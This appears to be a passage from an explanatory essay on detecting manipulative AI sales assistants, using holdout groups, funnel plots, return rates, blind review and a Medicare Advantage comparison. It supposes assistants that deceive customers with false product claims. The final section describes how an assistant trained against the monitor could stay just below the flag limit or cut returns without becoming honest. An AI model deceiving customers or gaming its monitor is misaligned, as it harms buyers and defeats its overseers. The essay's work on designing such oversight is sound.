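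A shop can get a more precise answer by randomising only the customers who ask for help. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied 44,614 such customers on an international shopping platform. Some got a chatbot, and the others got an automatic notice that no help was available. The chatbot raised the share who bought something by 1.3 percentage points, a relative increase of 21.7%. Being refused help may annoy customers, which would exaggerate the chatbot's effect, so the study also compared the chatbot with human agents and found that the two performed similarly.

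The kettle shop could instead send some customers who open the chat to an assistant that only answers questions from the catalogue. The difference in sales would show what the main assistant's sales technique adds.

### Limits that narrow with more conversations

We can conclude little from an 18% success rate after 50 conversations, but much more after 5,000. A funnel plot accounts for this by showing each assistant as a dot, placed by its number of conversations and its success rate, with limits around the expected rate that narrow as the number of conversations grows. In *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2004), the statistician David Spiegelhalter recommended the method for comparing institutions.

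For an expected rate p₀ and n conversations, limits at three standard errors are

p₀ ± 3√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

These limits allow only for chance, but honest assistants also differ in quality, and some have better kettles to sell. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion. To allow for it, the overseer adds a term to the formula:

p₀ ± 3√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n + τ²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates among honest assistants. The table uses an expected rate of 12% and a τ of 1.5 percentage points.

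| Conversations | Upper limit, chance only | Upper limit, chance and real differences |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| 400 | 16.9% | 18.6% |
| 2,500 | 13.9% | 16.9% |
| 8,000 | 13.1% | 16.6% |

With the chance-only limits, an honest assistant with a true rate of 14% would probably trigger the flag after 8,000 conversations. The wider limits avoid this, but they depend on τ, which does not shrink as data accumulate. If τ were 2 points instead of 1.5, the upper limit would never fall below 18%, so the monitor would not flag an assistant that sells at that rate even after a million conversations.

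Differences between real sites can be large. Tannenbaum estimates from his results that Javo's revenue gain on a new site would probably fall between 2.3% and 17.7%. The overseer should estimate τ only from assistants that reviewers have checked, because manipulative ones would widen the limits, much as widespread misconduct would have at Wells Fargo.

The overseer can put assistants with different forecasts on one chart by plotting each one's actual sales divided by its expected sales. *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios* describes this version of the chart for health-care data.

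### Three assistants, one of them exposed

Suppose three shops each use an assistant that has 8,000 conversations with customers and an expected rate of 12%. Without the assistant, 8% of these customers in each shop would have bought something, and they would have returned 5% of their purchases.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that end in a sale | 12% | 18% | 18% |
| Above the 16.6% limit | No | Yes | Yes |
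| Lift in sales | 4 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Sales reversed | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| Conversations that end in a sale the customer keeps | 11.4% | 9.9% | 17.1% |
| Lift in kept sales | 3.8 points | 2.3 points | 9.5 points |

The flag fires for B and C, which have identical sales figures. But customers reverse nearly half of B's sales, leaving it with fewer kept sales than A. For every 100 conversations, B adds ten sales and 7.7 reversals, so the extra reversals equal 77% of the extra sales, far above B's overall reversal rate of 45%.

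B's reversals justify an investigation, but they don't prove manipulation, because a faulty batch of kettles would also cause many returns. The overseer can check whether people in the holdout group who bought the same kettles returned them as often. If they didn't, the cause is probably B's conversations, which may contain false claims or just careless recommendations.

The shop should calculate the reversal rate after the returns period has ended. Fang and colleagues tracked returns for a year and found no significant increase with the chatbot. They caution that returns can understate dissatisfaction when sending something back is expensive or inconvenient.

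### Early exits from Medicare Advantage

American health insurance has a real reversal measure of this kind. People on Medicare, the government's insurance mainly for those aged 65 and over, can choose a private Medicare Advantage plan instead of the government's own coverage, called traditional Medicare. Insurance agents earn much more when a customer chooses Medicare Advantage rather than traditional Medicare, according to the American Institutes for Research (2026).

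Researchers measure the share of people who leave a newly chosen plan within three months. Em Balkan of Brown University said on Health Affairs' *A Health Podyssey* (2026) that this share rose from 3.5% in 2017 to 12.2% in 2022. Balkan doesn't know why each person left. Some may have found that the plan did not cover their doctor or medicines, while others may have fallen ill and needed different cover. Since 2019, members have also been able to switch between private plans from January to March, so part of the rise may have happened because leaving became easier.

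The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required Medicare drug plans to take back an agent's pay if the customer left in the first three months. New Horizons' *Medicare Rapid Disenrollment*, a marketing firm's guide for agents, describes a similar penalty for Medicare Advantage. These penalties discourage bad sales, but they also give agents a reason to persuade unhappy customers to stay past the third month.

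A reversal rate is much more useful when somebody asks people why they left. In 2007, about 21% of members left one type of private Medicare plan that officials acknowledged had a high incidence of improper marketing. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which oversees these plans, had stopped surveying people about their reasons after 2005, so it couldn't tell how many had left because an agent misled them, according to *Medicare Advantage* (2009), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The kettle shop could avoid this problem by asking every customer who returns a kettle whether it matched the assistant's description.

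The average can also hide differences in who leaves. GAO later examined 126 contracts with above-average exit rates in 2014. In 35 of them, people in poor health were substantially more likely to leave than healthier members, which suggests those plans served sick people badly.

Counting exits from Medicare plans can understate or overstate the number of bad sales. The Medicare Rights Center points out that some people stay in an unsuitable plan because they can't afford the extra insurance they would need after leaving. Others leave only because their plan has closed. RAND's *Disruptions in Medicare Advantage Coverage in 2026* puts these forced exits at about 10% of members in 2026, up from an average of 1% a year between 2018 and 2024. A reversal rate should exclude forced exits, just as the kettle shop should exclude returns caused by a safety recall.

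CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) updated the public star ratings of plans in April 2026. The 2029 ratings will no longer count how many members choose to leave, according to the law firm Reed Smith. CMS said it is difficult to know why members leave, according to a news report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026).

The health department's inspector general is searching the same kind of data, enrolment and exit records, for unusual patterns that may reveal improper influence by insurers. Until now, whistleblowers have exposed most such schemes, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Enrollment Manipulation Schemes* (2025). The project is the closest official counterpart to the monitor described here, although it concerns insurers rather than AI. The inspector general expects to finish it in the 2027 fiscal year.

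### Reading conversations without knowing the outcome

Reviewers read a random sample of conversations from each flagged assistant and from some unflagged ones. They do not know which assistant they are reading, whether it was flagged, or whether the customer bought or returned anything. A reviewer who knew that a customer had returned a kettle would probably judge the assistant's advice more harshly.

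The reviewers compare each claim with the shop's records for that day and check whether the recommendation suited the needs the customer described. Tannenbaum's auditors used a similar list. For example, they marked "Only 2 rooms left" as false scarcity if 14 rooms were available, and they counted any push after a clear refusal.

A clean sample does not rule out rare deception. If reviewers find no deception in n conversations, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 200 conversations this limit is 1.5%, which would allow up to about 120 misled customers among C's 8,000. A clean sample of 2,000 would lower the limit to 0.15%.

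Reading unflagged conversations reveals manipulation that the flag misses. Suppose the overseer monitors 50 assistants and flags five. Reviewers find manipulation by three of the flagged assistants and two of the 45 unflagged ones. The flag caught three of the five manipulative assistants (60%) and wrongly flagged two of the 45 honest ones (4.4%), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 13.5. This estimate is rough because there are so few cases, but an overseer who read only flagged conversations could not make one.

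### Deciding about C

Customers keep 95% of what they buy from C. This may be because it asks good questions and recommends good kettles, or because it tells people in soft-water areas that they need a £60 kettle with a limescale filter. The kettle works, so these customers never learn that a £25 one would have worked just as well.

A low reversal rate doesn't rule out manipulation. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people steered by a chatbot towards sponsored books kept them about as often as other participants kept theirs. Satisfaction scores may not help either, because *AI Watchdog* notes that users often mistake manipulative chatbot dialogue for ordinary helpfulness. People also rarely noticed false claims in the political persuasion experiments, and ChatGPT users gave good ratings to flattery.

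The overseer has to check C's claims and its customers' needs directly. Local water data would show whether C's customers need a filter. A kettle expert could also choose a kettle for each customer after reading what they said about their needs, but not C's replies. If C recommends the expensive kettle to 70% of customers and the expert recommends it to 25%, the overseer needs to find out why.

Test customers can help because the overseer knows in advance what each one needs. CMS used this approach in 2007, when it sent representatives undercover to insurance sales events, according to GAO.

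If the filter claim turns out to be false, the shop should tell every affected customer and offer a refund. It can learn how much the claim mattered by writing to a randomly chosen half of them a week before the rest. Suppose 30% of the first half ask for a refund that week, compared with 2% of the other half. The correction would then have led about 28% to seek a refund for a purchase that had looked like a success. If C's claims are true and its recommendations match the expert's, its high success rate is no reason to interfere.

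Assistant A needs the same checks from time to time. Its success rate is normal, but a poor assistant that would honestly sell to only 9% of customers could reach 12% by deceiving some of them.

### Who could require or run these checks

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI practices that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban covers only practices that cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Selling someone a needlessly expensive kettle probably would not qualify, but talking people into loans they couldn't afford might. A regulator could learn from a holdout group that an assistant changed what people did, but would still need evidence of harm. EU consumer law is more relevant to the kettle shop because it bans misleading sales claims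 without requiring significant harm.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the serious risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The code is voluntary and applies to the companies that develop the models, not to shops that use them. Developers can't observe real sales and returns before they release a model. Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests at that stage should therefore measure manipulative behaviour as well as its results.

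Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. One of them concerns models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) called this threshold "exploratory" in March 2026. The threshold depends on a model's capabilities, so an unusual sales record in one shop would not trigger it.

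The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, includes records of real conversations among its methods for studying influence. Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, ranks five methods by cost and complexity:

1. tests of whether a model refuses to influence people
2. automated conversations with simulated users
3. experts who try to provoke bad behaviour
4. analysis of chat logs after release
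5. randomised experiments with people

Gausen thinks the first two methods are the most common. Her team prefers randomised experiments for measuring effects on people, because those effects depend on the user and the situation as well as on the model's words. The kettle shop's monitor combines the last two methods.

None of these rules and programmes requires a shop to measure its assistant's success rate or compare it with a holdout group. A company that supplies assistants to many shops could do this most easily, because it has the data for a funnel plot. But it profits from high sales, as Amazon did from Prime subscriptions, so an independent auditor should choose the conversations to review and publish the results.

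### Privacy and cost

An overseer can count sales and returns with little personal information, but needs the conversations to check what the assistant said. The platform that Fang and colleagues studied withheld its transcripts to protect confidentiality and customers' privacy, so the researchers could measure the chatbot's effect on sales but not how much of it came from better information and how much from persuasive writing. Without transcripts, an overseer could not tell whether C was honest.

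Removing names and addresses before review reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Tannenbaum's company checked 2,500 conversations after automatically removing personal details, and about four (0.16%) still contained some. The shop could keep the full transcripts on its own systems, use software to check every claim there, and give outside reviewers only a small cleaned sample.

Protecting customers' privacy also makes targeted manipulation harder to detect. Javo had instructions not to ask about or infer customers' health or financial hardship, so an overseer can't easily tell whether the assistant treats people in financial trouble differently. Overseers can avoid this problem by using test customers with invented circumstances, which requires no private information about real people.

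If an assistant raises revenue by 10%, hiding it from a holdout group of a fifth of visitors costs the shop about 2% of its usual revenue while the test runs. A shop that can't afford this could run the test for one month each quarter or after each major update, but it would then miss changes between tests.

Human review would take 200 hours in total if two reviewers each read 200 conversations from each of ten assistants, at three minutes per conversation. That is too much for a single small shop but manageable for a supplier that serves thousands of shops.

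### Training an assistant to stay below the limit

An assistant that a supplier trains against the flag may learn to stay just below the limit, like the fraudsters who keep fake clicks close to the average. If it could honestly sell to 12% of customers but misled enough of them to reach 16%, it would make 320 extra sales over 8,000 conversations without triggering the flag. It could also lower its reversal rate without becoming more honest, for example by recommending products that are too bulky to send back.

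Training against the reviewers' checklist carries a similar risk. Tannenbaum's company trained Javo on 34,000 examples that taught it rules such as not inventing discounts or product claims, and filtered its replies for several pressure tactics. The auditors then looked for largely the same faults. They found few, which suggests that the training and filters worked but is weak evidence about tactics that were not on the list. Some reviewers should therefore read the assistant's replies without a checklist, and the supplier should keep their findings out of its training.

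Suppliers may lose few sales by training for honesty directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that efforts to reduce manipulation could also make AI systems less useful. But with simulated customers, Javo scored 7.01 out of 10 for selling, compared with 7.13 for a version without the honesty training. If real customers respond similarly, a supplier would gain little by letting its assistant mislead them.
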